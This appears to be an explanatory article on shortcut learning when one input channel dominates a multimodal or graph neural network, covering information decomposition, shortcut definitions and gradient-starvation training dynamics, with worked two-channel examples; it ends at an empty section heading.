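# Shortcut learning when one input channel dominates: how it arises, how attribution detects it, and whether rebalancing restores generalisation

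## What it means to rely on one input channel, and when that is a shortcut

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves a task using a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many separate failures of neural networks as shortcut learning. One image classifier recognised cows on grassland but failed on cows at the beach. Another model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

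Many networks receive several kinds of input at once, such as pixels and words, audio and video, or clinical images and health records (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*). Each kind is an input channel, which research on multimodal learning calls a modality. These networks often come to depend on one channel and make little use of the rest. The literature has several names for this state, including modality dominance, modality collapse and greedy learning (*Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Dominance is a different property from reliance on a shortcut, and a model can have either without the other.

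### How several channels enter a network

In late fusion, the simplest arrangement, a small network called an encoder turns each channel into a list of numbers, and a final layer joins the lists and computes the output. Each channel has its own encoder. If the final layer only adds up one score per channel, the value in one channel cannot change how another channel affects the output. Layers that multiply the lists together can represent such interactions.

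Graph neural networks mix their channels earlier. A graph consists of items (nodes) and links between them (edges), and it supplies three channels: the features of each node, the features of each edge, and the connections, meaning which nodes are linked. *Domain-informed graph neural networks* (2022) describes a network that estimates the energy of a molecule. Its node feature is the atom type, its edge feature is the distance between two atoms, and only bonded atoms exchange information. One variant adds the bond type to the edge features. Another lets every pair of atoms exchange information, which changes the connections but not the atom types.

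Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the general form of the computation. Each node $v$ holds a state $h_v$, a list of numbers that starts out as its node features. In every round a function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and a function $U$ turns the node's old state and the sum of the messages into its new state:

$$h_v \leftarrow U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})\Big)$$

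Node features enter through the states $h_v$ and $h_w$, edge features through $e_{vw}$, and the connections through $N(v)$, the set of neighbours over which the sum runs. After the last round, a readout function combines all node states into a prediction for the whole graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) still describes almost every graph network in use by this scheme, but allows any operation that does not depend on the order of the neighbours in place of the sum.

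The message function $M$ determines how a network can use a channel, even before training starts. Gilmer and colleagues point out that one early design concatenates the neighbour's state with the edge feature. Summing these messages adds up states and edge features separately, so the network cannot match each edge feature to its neighbour. In the widely used graph convolutional network, the message is the neighbour's state times a constant, so edge features are not used. Designs that Bahi calls more expressive use the edge feature to generate the matrix that transforms the neighbour's state.

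The functions $M$, $U$ and the readout are neural networks, and *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules* (2018) notes that gradient descent can optimise all of them. Gradient descent reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs depart from the correct labels. For each parameter, it computes how a small change would affect the average loss over the training data, then moves all parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss depends only on outputs and labels, so two models that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, whichever input channels they rely on.

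The usual test of a trained model does not reveal a shortcut either. Researchers split their data at random and hold one part back for testing. This in-distribution test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a cue that worked in training works there too. In a shifted test set, the relation between a channel and the label differs from that in training.

### A two-channel example

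A hypothetical example makes the difference exact. The label is +1 or −1, equally often. A model receives one number from each of two channels, an edge signal and a node signal. The edge signal is +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of training cases. The node signal is +1 or −1 and agrees in 85%. Given the label, the two signals err independently. On the shifted test set, the edge signal's agreement with the label falls to 50%, which is chance, while the node signal's stays at 85%.

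The best predictor for the training data adds up log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of +1 and the probability of −1. The sign of the edge signal contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the sign of the node signal contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. When the signals agree, the total is 4.68, which gives a confidence of 99%. In a conflict example, where they point to different labels, the total is 1.21 in favour of the edge signal, which gives a confidence of 77%. The node signal therefore changes the confidence but never the decision. The sizes of the signals, 3 for edge and 1 for node, make no difference to this predictor because it applies a smaller coefficient to the larger signal (0.98 per unit against 1.73). They do affect gradient descent, because a larger signal is easier for a network to learn.

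| Which signal is right | Training data | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80.75% | 42.5% |
| Edge signal only | 14.25% | 7.5% |
| Node signal only | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| Neither | 0.75% | 7.5% |

The best predictor is right exactly when the edge signal is right, so its accuracy is 95% in distribution and 50% under shift. A model that uses only the node signal is 85% accurate in both settings. Under shift, conflict examples rise from 18.5% to 50% of the data. The best predictor is still 77% confident on each of them, but it is right on only 15%.

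### Information, reliance and dominance

Statements such as "the model uses the edge channel because it is more informative" conflate several quantities. One is how much information a channel alone provides about the label. In the example, this is 0.71 bits for the edge signal and 0.39 bits for the node signal, out of the 1 bit needed to determine the label.

A different quantity is the information that a channel adds to the others. Both signals together provide 0.79 bits, so the node signal adds only 0.08 to what the edge signal already gives. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explained such gaps by splitting the total into parts. Information is unique when one channel has it and the other does not, as when one channel is a copy of the label and the other is constant. It is redundant when either channel would supply it, as when both are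 copies of the label. It is synergistic when it appears only in the combination. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) states the relations for two channels in current notation, where $R$ is redundant, $U$ unique and $S$ synergistic information about the label $Y$:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

A channel therefore provides its redundant and unique information when used alone, and adds its unique and synergistic information when the other channel is already known. In the example, Williams and Beer's measure gives 0.39 bits of redundant information, 0.32 bits unique to the edge signal, none unique to the node signal and 0.08 bits of synergistic information. The node signal has no unique information because a noisier copy of the edge signal would predict the label exactly as well. It still helps when combined with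 the edge signal, because it separates the cases in which the edge signal warrants 99% confidence from those in which it warrants 77%.

The split depends on how the data are represented. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) described the same data points once by horizontal and vertical position and once by angle and distance. The total information was the same, but the split was very different.

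Reliance is how far a trained model's outputs depend on a channel, so it is a property of the model and not of the data. The edge-following model and the node-only model receive identical data, but their reliance is opposite. Researchers commonly measure reliance by interfering with a channel. *MSCR* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against dominance, replaces one channel's representation with that of an unrelated sample and records how much the prediction changes. It states that this sensitivity score is a proxy for reliance and does not measure the information in a channel. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) masks a channel, for example by removing the recognised text from a document image. It then measures how far the distribution of outputs moves, adds any rise in the loss, and normalises the results so that the channels can be compared. Reliance can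 also be measured with attribution methods, which divide a model's output numerically among its inputs.

How much a predictor relies on a channel also depends on whether we measure its decisions or its log-odds. For the best predictor in the example, swapping in a random edge signal flips the decision half the time, while swapping in a random node signal never does. The edge channel therefore has all the influence on decisions, but only 63% of the influence on log-odds (2.94, against 1.73 for the node channel).

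Liang and colleagues showed that the information in a model's predictions can differ from the information in its data, and that the difference depends partly on how the model combines its channels. They built synthetic datasets that each held a little over half a bit of a single kind of information, trained ten families of fusion model on them, and decomposed the predictions in the same way as the data. On average, the models captured 0.41 bits of redundant information, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergistic information. Additive fusion captured only 0.09 bits of synergistic information, while a design that multiplies the channels together captured 0.33.

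Dominance means that a model relies on one channel much more than on the others. *MSCR* defines it as relying "too heavily" on the readily accessible cues of one channel. That definition assumes the reliance is excessive, which needs evidence, so the neutral definition is more useful here.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting decision rules into nested sets according to the data they work on. Some rules fail on the training data. Others solve the training data but fail on an in-distribution test set, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both of these but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. The rules that work on all three include the intended solution.

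Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network of three layers to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and location. Location, shape or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would each have been enough to classify the training pictures. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right choice, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

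Whether reliance on one channel is a shortcut depends on which changes in conditions matter, and inspecting the model or its training data cannot show which ones do. By the definition above, the edge-following rule in the two-channel example is a shortcut, since it scores 95% in distribution and 50% under shift. But if the node signal turned into noise instead and the edge signal stayed at 95%, the same model would still score 95%, and the node-only model would drop to chance.

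Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe three complementary ways in which current research understands a shortcut. One goes by failure under shift, as Geirhos and colleagues do. Another calls a feature a shortcut when its correlation with the label is not causal, and a third when small adversarial changes to the input can upset it. Their own definition compares two features, α and β, each of which takes as many values as there are classes. It works on pairs of samples. Let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the pairs that differ in α and share the same β, and $\Omega_\beta$ the pairs that differ in β and share α. For a model $f$ and true labels $Y$,

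$$S_k(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)=f(X_j)\} - \mathbf{1}\{Y(X_i)=Y(X_j)\} \mid \Omega_k\right]$$

A strongly negative $S_\alpha$ means that the model separates pairs of inputs because they differ in α, even though their labels match. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β when $S_\alpha < S_\beta$. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores and ranges from 0 to 1.

The definition assumes that the input determines the label. Two noisy signals do not determine it, but one can take the same averages over labelled cases. For the edge-following model on the shifted test set, $S$ is −0.745 for the edge signal and +0.745 for the node signal, a bias of 0.745. On the training distribution the bias is still 0.23, although no predictor does better there than this model. The node-only model also has a shortcut by this definition, because the node signal is a shortcut relative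 to the edge signal, with a bias of 0.77 on the training distribution and 0.26 under shift. Comparing pairs shows clearly which cue a model follows when the cues disagree, but the result depends on the chosen population of samples, just as the older definition depends on the chosen shifted test set.

Li and colleagues call a feature "core" if two samples share its value exactly when they share a label. They prove that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to any other feature, for any model. They also prove that if a core feature exists and the model's accuracy is strictly between 0% and 100%, some feature is a shortcut relative to it. The model's own output is usually such a feature. Because shortcuts are so easy to find, the size of the bias and the identity of the cue are more informative than the mere existence of a shortcut.

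*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines shortcut bias differently, as how much a model relies on a suspect cue minus how much the statistically optimal classifier for the same data would rely on it. The edge-following predictor in the example is the optimal classifier, so its bias on this measure is zero.

The two standards identify different faults. Relying on a channel more than is optimal is a training fault that a better procedure could remove using the same data. The edge-following predictor doesn't have this fault but still loses 45 points of accuracy. Fixing it would require information that the training data don't contain, such as examples from the new conditions or a reason to distrust the edge channel.

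### From dominance to shortcut

The inference from "one channel dominates" to "the model has learned a shortcut" can now be set out in full. For the edge and node channels it needs these claims:

- The model's outputs depend much more on the edge channel than on the node channel.
- The node channel carries information about the label that the model leaves unused.
- The link between the edge channel and the label breaks under a change of conditions that matters.
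- Under that change the node channel, alone or in combination, still predicts the label.

Measuring dominance shows only that the model depends on one channel. If that channel's link to the label also breaks, the model has a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Whether a better model was available depends on the node channel, whose link survives. A model can have a shortcut without leaving information unused, although unused information is what people usually mean when they complain of dominance. The best predictor in the example is a shortcut even though it extracts all 0.79 bits from its two signals.

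Failing to use available information can still be a fault, and it sometimes accompanies dominance by one channel. *When Language Overrules* (2025) examined whether multimodal language models attend to text at the expense of other inputs only when those inputs are uninformative. In the group of cases with the least text dominance, where the model gave images relatively more attention, removing the images raised accuracy from 15% to 20%. The model neglected images most where they carried the most information for the decision. Attention is only one proxy for reliance, and the paper limits the finding to the setting it tested, but the result is a reason to check each case for neglected information.

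#### A channel that really determines the label

Dominance is harmless when the other channel adds no information about the target. Liang and colleagues found a case close to this in data on lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, where the task was to predict patient outcomes from microscope images of tissue and from genomic measurements. Nearly all of the information measures were close to zero, except for 0.06 bits unique to the genomic channel. This fits earlier work in which models using only genomic data did well and models using only images did poorly. A network dominated by genomics on this dataset would therefore miss nothing measurable, and correcting it towards the images could only add noise.

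Such a channel is hard to recognise. Under Li and colleagues' theorem, a core feature is not a shortcut, but a feature counts as core only if it matches the label over the whole sample space. In the training pictures of stars and moons, location matched the label as perfectly as shape did, so no one could tell from those pictures alone which feature was core. Saying that a channel determines the label implies that the link will hold outside the data, and that claim has to be supported by knowledge of the mechanism (why this gene affects that tumour) or by tests under changed conditions.

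#### Two channels that duplicate each other

Suppose the node signal were an exact copy of the edge signal's sign, so that both agree with the label in the same 95% of training cases. Each channel alone then carries 0.71 bits of information about the label, and neither adds anything to the other. A model may use the edge channel, the node channel or the average of the two, and its training loss and in-distribution accuracy can be identical in all three cases. Because the channels never conflict, the sets of pairs in Li and colleagues' definition are empty and the shortcut bias is undefined.

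If the edge channel later turns to noise, the model that used it falls to 50% accuracy, and the model that used the node channel stays at 95%. The averaging model faces a tie in half the cases, guesses on those, and scores 72.5% whichever channel fails. If both failures are equally likely, a model that relies on one channel also has an expected accuracy of 72.5%. Spreading reliance over duplicate channels therefore protects against the worst outcome but does not raise average accuracy. Total dominance here makes accuracy depend on which channel fails, but it is not evidence of a defect in learning.

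Duplicate channels also distort measurements of reliance. Blanking out either channel doesn't change the averaging model's decisions, because the other channel still carries the sign. A test that suppresses one channel at a time would therefore detect no reliance on either.

#### An exclusive-or task

In an exclusive-or task, the label depends on whether two signals match. Suppose the label is +1 when the edge and node signals have the same sign and −1 when they differ. If each sign is positive half the time, neither signal alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it. Liang and colleagues' estimators correctly score such a task as 1 bit of synergy and nothing else. A model that relied on one channel would be right only 50% of the time, even on the training data. This would be a failure to learn the task rather than a shortcut, and the usual test set would reveal it.

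This changes if the node signal is positive in 90% of training cases. The label then equals the sign of the edge signal in 90% of cases, so a model that copies the edge signal scores 90% in distribution and 50% once the node signal is balanced again. Copying the edge signal is a shortcut, even though that signal belongs in the correct rule and the rule never changed. Testing each channel alone would mislead, because the node signal by itself still provides zero bits about the label. A researcher who trained a node-only model would find it at chance and conclude that the network was right to neglect the channel. Combined with the edge signal, however, the node signal supplies the missing 0.47 bits.

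The swapping method can make one channel appear dominant even in a model that uses no shortcut, having learned the correct rule and making no errors under any balance of the signals. This method replaces each channel in turn with its value from an unrelated sample. On the imbalanced data, swapping the edge signal flips the model's decision in 50% of cases, nearly three times the 18% for the node signal, because most node signals are alike.

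Tasks with a large synergistic part are common. Liang and colleagues estimate that synergy makes up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0 and 83% in CLEVR, two datasets of questions about images. Recent systems do not necessarily use this synergistic information. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) tested models that accept both video and audio, and found that even on questions designed to require both, most of the sensory information behind the models' decisions was unique to one channel, more often the visual one.

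## Why one channel wins during training

Gradient descent changes an encoder only to the extent that the change would reduce the whole network's remaining error. When several encoders feed one output, the first to reduce that error leaves less for the others to reduce. Most explanations of dominance start from this effect, but they differ on whether the slower channel catches up later and whether a perfectly trained network would have used it more.

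### The shared error term

For late fusion, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, derive the effect in a few lines. Let $\Phi^i$ be the list of numbers that encoder $i$ produces. The final layer multiplies each list by its own block of weights $W^i$ and adds the results to a constant $b$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i W^i\,\Phi^i(x) + b$$

The output $f$ holds one score per class. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_h$, and the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$. Its derivative with respect to the score of class $h$ is

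$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_h} = p_h - \mathbf{1}\{h = y\}$$

This error term is close to zero when the network already gives the correct class a probability near 1. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights $W^i$ is the error term times $\Phi^i$, and the gradient for the encoder's parameters is the error term times the derivative of $W^i\Phi^i$. The same error term therefore multiplies every channel's gradient, regardless of which channel produced the scores. Once the dominant channel fits an example, the error term on that example shrinks, and the weaker encoder's gradient shrinks with it, however little that encoder has learned.

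Xu and colleagues looked for the effect in CREMA-D, a dataset of video and audio recordings of actors expressing emotions. They compared the two encoders inside a jointly trained network with networks trained on audio alone or video alone. Both encoders did worse than their separately trained counterparts, and the gap was larger for video. This fits the derivation but does not prove it, because joint training optimises how well the encoders perform together, not how well each performs alone.

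### Two steps of gradient descent on the two-channel example

The example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. Let the model be $f = w_e x_e + w_n x_n$, with one weight for the edge signal and one for the node signal, and train it with the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-yf})$, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. Each step then adds to a weight the step size times the average of

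$$y\,x\,\sigma(-yf), \qquad \sigma(-yf) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{yf}}$$

The factor $\sigma(-yf)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, and both weights share it. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 1. (The gradients below are in the direction that lowers the loss.)

At the start, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one half in every case. The edge signal is right in 95% of cases and wrong in 5%, so the average of $y\,x_e$ is 3 × 0.90 = 2.70, and the first gradient is half of that, 1.35. The node signal's average is 0.70 and its first gradient is 0.35. After one step, the edge signal contributes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 to the output and the node signal contributes 0.35. The gap grows from a factor of about four in the gradients to nearly twelve in the contributions because the signal's size, which already scaled the gradient, also multiplies the new weight.

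The second node gradient comes from four groups of cases:

| Which signal is right | Share of training data | Probability on the wrong label after step one | Contribution to the second node gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80.75% | 1.2% | +0.010 |
| Edge signal only | 14.25% | 2.4% | −0.003 |
| Node signal only | 4.25% | 97.6% | +0.041 |
| Neither | 0.75% | 98.8% | −0.007 |

The total is about 0.04. A model trained on the node signal alone would have had a second gradient of 0.26, so the edge signal has cut the node signal's gradient to less than a sixth of that.

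About 84% of the remaining gradient comes from the 5% of cases in which the edge signal is wrong. The node signal is most useful in these cases, so the gradient, though small, keeps increasing the node weight. The node weight reaches half of its final value of 1.73 after 14 steps and 90% after about 65. Meanwhile, the edge weight falls from 1.35 to 0.98, having overshot in the first step.

The catch-up depends on the rare cases where the edge signal is wrong. If the signal had been right in every training case, the second node gradient would have been about 0.004, a tenth as large. In a training set of 1,000 cases, there are about 50 of these exceptions. A large network can memorise them, unlike a logistic model with two weights. The error term is then close to zero for every training case, so the node encoder receives almost no gradient.

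### Predictive signals and available signals

In this example, the edge signal is both right more often and larger. Hermann and colleagues call a feature *predictive* to the extent that it reliably indicates the training labels, and *available* to the extent that a network can easily extract it from the input. The size of a signal is a simple case of availability.

After the first step, a signal of size $k$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}k^2c$ to the output, where $c$, its predictivity, is the share of cases in which it is right minus the share in which it is wrong. The contribution therefore grows with the square of the signal's size but only linearly with its predictivity. If the two signals swapped sizes, so that the edge signal was ±1 and the node signal ±3, the edge signal would contribute 0.45 after one step and the node signal 3.15. The model would then follow the node signal whenever the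 two conflict, even though the node signal is right less often.

The best predictor for the training data is the same in both versions, so the channel that dominates early in training can differ from the one that dominates in the best predictor. Even with the original sizes, the edge signal has 92% of the influence on log-odds after one step, compared with 63% in the best predictor. A model stopped then would have a shortcut bias on Hermann and colleagues' measure, which counts only reliance beyond that of the best predictor. Further training would remove the bias from this particular model, because its loss has a single minimum and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

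### A phase in which the network uses one channel

With an encoder and a final layer in sequence, a channel's effect on the output is a product of weights, and training proceeds in jumps. Zhang, Latham and Saxe analysed this in deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, restate their two-layer case, a regression with squared error and late fusion. Write $u_k$ for the product of the encoder weight and the final weight of channel $k$, $C_{yk}$ for the correlation of that channel with the target, and $C_{jk}$ for the correlation between channels $j$ and $k$, all without rescaling for size. For channel 1, both gradients contain the factor

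$$\Psi_1 = C_{y1} - u_1 C_{11} - u_2 C_{21}$$

The gradient of the encoder weight is $\Psi_1$ times the final weight, and the gradient of the final weight is $\Psi_1$ times the encoder weight. If both weights start near zero, so do their gradients. The weights then grow roughly exponentially at the rate $\Psi_1$, so one channel's weights grow large while the other's are still negligible. The network reaches a plateau where the first channel fits the target as well as it can alone and the second channel's weights are close to zero. All gradients there are tiny, although the loss is not at its minimum.

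In the two-channel example, with the labels as regression targets, $\Psi$ starts at 2.7 for the edge signal and 0.7 for the node signal. By the time the network has fitted the edge signal, the node signal's rate has dropped to 0.13, because the edge signal already accounts for most of what the node signal could predict. If the starting weights are very small, the network takes about 16 times as long to start learning the node signal as the edge signal. If a researcher stopped training on the plateau before the network learned the node signal, the edge signal would dominate completely.

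A network can learn the less useful channel first. Fernando and colleagues trained a toy network in which the channel learned first lowered the loss less than the channel learned second, an outcome known in the theory as superficial modality preference. Swapping the signal sizes in the two-channel example produces the same outcome. The network then learns the node signal first, at a rate of 2.1 against 0.9 for the edge signal, although the node signal alone could remove only 49% of the squared error and the edge signal alone could remove 81%.

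Zhang, Latham and Saxe also showed that the single-channel phase lasts longer the deeper in the network the channels meet, so it is longer with late fusion than with early fusion. When the data don't determine all the parameters, a long phase can harm generalisation and leave a permanent bias towards one channel. Their proofs are for linear networks and carry over to nonlinear ones only in certain settings.

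### Competition decided by the initial weights

In these accounts, the properties of the data determine which channel wins. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that chance can determine it too. In their model, each class has a characteristic pattern in each of two channels, and an input is a mixture of a few patterns plus noise. The pattern of the correct class is usually strong, but with a small probability $\mu_r$ it is weaker in channel $r$ than the patterns of wrong classes, so channel $r$ alone cannot identify the class. The network uses late fusion, with a one-layer encoder for each channel and a fixed final layer that adds up the encoders' outputs.

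A network trained on channel $r$ alone reaches zero training error and a test error of about $\mu_r$, which is nearly the best that this channel allows. A jointly trained network also reaches zero training error, but for each class it learns the pattern in only one of the channels. The proof follows a quantity $\Gamma$, the alignment between a class pattern and the neuron that matches it best. Early in training $\Gamma$ grows approximately as

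$$\Gamma \leftarrow \Gamma + \eta A\,\Gamma^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is roughly constant. Growth of this kind magnifies small leads. With $q = 3$ and equal rates, an alignment that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 at a time when a rival that started at 0.010 has only reached 0.10. By then the network has begun to fit the examples and the shared error is falling, so the rival stays close to its initial level until training has almost converged.

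A stronger pattern makes a channel more likely to win, but Huang and colleagues show that the weaker channel keeps some chance of winning however large the difference is. If $p_r$ is the probability that channel $r$ wins and $\mu_r$ is the share of inputs on which it fails, the test error of joint training is about $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$. Suppose the channels fail on 2% and 6% of inputs and the better one wins 70% of the time. Joint training then gives an error of 3.2%, against 2% for the better channel alone. If the failures were independent, the channels would fail together on only 0.12% of inputs, so joint training loses almost all the benefit of having two channels.

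The strict winner-takes-all result depends on the growth rule, which comes from the assumed activation function. One of the bounds is also weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. The theorem shows that the losing encoder, tested alone, has an error of at least $1/K$ for $K$ classes, which they describe as almost random guessing. Random guessing would give an error of $1 - 1/K$, whereas a network would have an error of $1/K$ if it failed completely on just one class.

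Their experiment supports the class-by-class account. They trained networks to classify items from images and text, then tested the joint network's image encoder on its own. Its accuracy fell to zero on classes such as "fabric" and "business", although a network trained on images alone had recognised some of these items. The best single-channel network also outperformed the joint one. Measuring dominance as an average over the whole dataset may therefore hide that the network relies on images for some classes and text for others.

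### Gradient starvation

The same mechanism operates between any features, including those that share an encoder. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for it. The paper considers a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction have a second. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rare one, which slows the learning of the rare feature. A feature can therefore gain an early lead through its frequency as well as its size.

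Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition. They study very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters during training, and decompose what such a network can learn into separate directions, which they call features. Feature $i$ has a strength $s_i$. The trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to feature $j$, which measures how far its outputs use that feature to separate the classes. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

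$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making one feature stronger leaves the trained network with a smaller response to the other. This has been proved for a two-class task with cross-entropy loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), when two features differ in strength and their learning is weakly coupled. The evidence for other cases comes from experiments.

This definition concerns the end of training, so a channel can have a small gradient for many steps without being starved. In the two-channel example, the gradient shrinks during training, but there is no starvation by this definition because, without weight decay, the final contributions are 2.94 and 1.73 whatever the size of the edge signal.

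A small experiment shows when a network will keep ignoring a useful input. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the groups interlocked slightly, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points a little, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was almost zero and its confidence was high, although the boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training did not produce the curved boundary, and neither did dropout, weight decay, or a different optimiser or architecture.

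The shift removed every example that the horizontal coordinate could not classify, which left no errors from which the network could learn the other coordinate. A perfectly reliable edge signal would have the same effect in the two-channel example. Pezeshki and colleagues note that ignoring weaker features can be beneficial when the same feature dominates in training and testing, because it protects the network from overfitting the weaker ones.

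### The greedy learner hypothesis

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that a network comes to rely on the channel it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. Their network differs from the one in the derivation above. Each channel has its own branch, fusion modules pass information between the branches at several depths, and each branch makes its own prediction. The final output is the average of these predictions, and training minimises the sum of the two branches' losses.

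Each branch has its own loss, but it can lower that loss either by learning from its own channel or by using information that the fusion modules bring in from the other. If the imported information is quicker to learn to use, the branch's own encoder receives little gradient. One channel can therefore dominate even when the branches do not share a single loss.

To measure dependence on the other channel, Wu and colleagues disable the import. Let $f_0$ be the branch for channel $m_0$, and let $f_0'$ be the same branch after the information from channel $m_1$ has given way to its average over the training data. With $A$ for test accuracy, the *conditional utilisation rate* of $m_1$ given $m_0$ is

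$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

The utilisation rate $u(m_1 \mid m_0)$ is the fraction of its accuracy that the $m_0$ branch loses without information from $m_1$. A model's imbalance is the difference between its two rates, $d_{\text{util}} = u(m_1 \mid m_0) - u(m_0 \mid m_1)$, which lies between −1 and 1. In one network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from depth, while the depth branch lost about 1% without colour.

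This rate needs a trained model and a test set. For use during training, they define a *conditional learning speed*. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the branch's own encoder and $\theta_0'$ the fusion parameters that carry the other channel's information to its prediction. After $t$ steps, the speed of $m_1$ given $m_0$ is

$$s_t = \ln R_t(\theta_0') - \ln R_t(\theta_0), \qquad R_t(\theta) = \sum_{j \le t} \left(\frac{\lVert g_j \rVert}{\lVert \theta^{(j)} \rVert}\right)^2$$

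where $g_j$ is the gradient for $\theta$ at step $j$ and $\theta^{(j)}$ the parameters after it. The speed is positive when the fusion parameters have changed more, relative to their size, than the encoder's parameters have.

Wu and colleagues trained 80 models on pairs of digit images (one grayscale, one with a colour that hints at the digit), 27 on front and rear views of 3D objects, and 60 on hand gestures. The models differed in initial weights and learning rate, and many were strongly imbalanced. Averaged over models, the size of $d_{\text{util}}$ was about 0.3 for digits, 0.1 for objects and 0.4 for gestures. When the researchers fed the same images into both branches, the imbalance was spread symmetrically around zero, so any single model's preference for one copy came from chance. The front and rear views are almost equally informative (89% and 88% accuracy alone), which may explain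 the small average imbalance for objects.

The distribution of learning speeds closely followed the distribution of utilisation rates, but this correlation could reflect some third property of the channels. Wu and colleagues also tested the cause more directly by altering the speeds during training. The average imbalance fell from about 0.4 to 0.3 on gestures and from 0.1 to about zero on objects. Speed thus seems to be a cause, although most of the imbalance on gestures remained.

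Stronger regularisation made the imbalance worse. When models were trained on the object views with penalties of different strengths on the absolute size of all weights, they relied more on one view as the penalty pushed more weights to almost zero. A penalty on weights adds to the training loss for each additional channel a model uses, which fits the role of weight decay in the starvation theorem.

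How much this dominance lowers accuracy depends on the test set. The jointly trained networks scored 90.1% on objects and 79.8% on gestures, slightly above the best single-channel networks at 89.3% and 77.6%. Huang and colleagues' finding that joint training does worse than the best channel alone therefore does not extend to every kind of fusion. On the digits, where colour no longer predicted the label well at test time, joint training scored 45.3%, compared with 99.1% for a network trained only on grayscale images.

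### Whether the slower channel catches up

The theories predict different outcomes from longer training. In the logistic model, the node weight always reaches its best value. In a linear network with enough data, the second channel is learned rapidly after the plateau. In Huang and colleagues' model, the losing channel is still unlearned when training has almost converged. The difference depends largely on whether any errors remain once the network has fitted the dominant channel. Wu and colleagues trained until their networks classified every training example correctly, and Huang and colleagues' theorem also ends with zero training error. A lag can then become permanent, because the error term vanishes before the slower encoder has learned much.

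*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) concludes that the first phase of training determines the outcome of fusion in deep networks. It used pairs of stereo images and several views of one object, so that neither source was more informative or easier to learn than the other, and still found critical periods. The paper also warns that results for wide, shallow networks do not transfer to the deep ones used in practice. That warning applies to the starvation theorem and to Huang and colleagues' one-layer encoders.

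*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) examined three systems that detect defects from colour and depth images. In all three, one channel suppressed the other during joint training, although the suppressed channel performed well when trained alone. Blurring the input images early in training lowered the final performance of every system, and longer training did not repair the damage. However, blurring removes information from a channel, while dominance only weakens the channel's gradient, so the experiment does not show that a lag caused by dominance is equally hard to repair.

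*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces the loss of a channel to the layers that combine the channels, rather than to speed. Single neurons in these layers respond to features from several channels, which entangles them. Networks also tend towards solutions that use few independent directions, which leaves little room to separate the features again. If this is right, giving the weaker encoder a larger gradient would not fully solve the problem, because the fault lies after the encoder.

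### A weaker channel that deteriorates late

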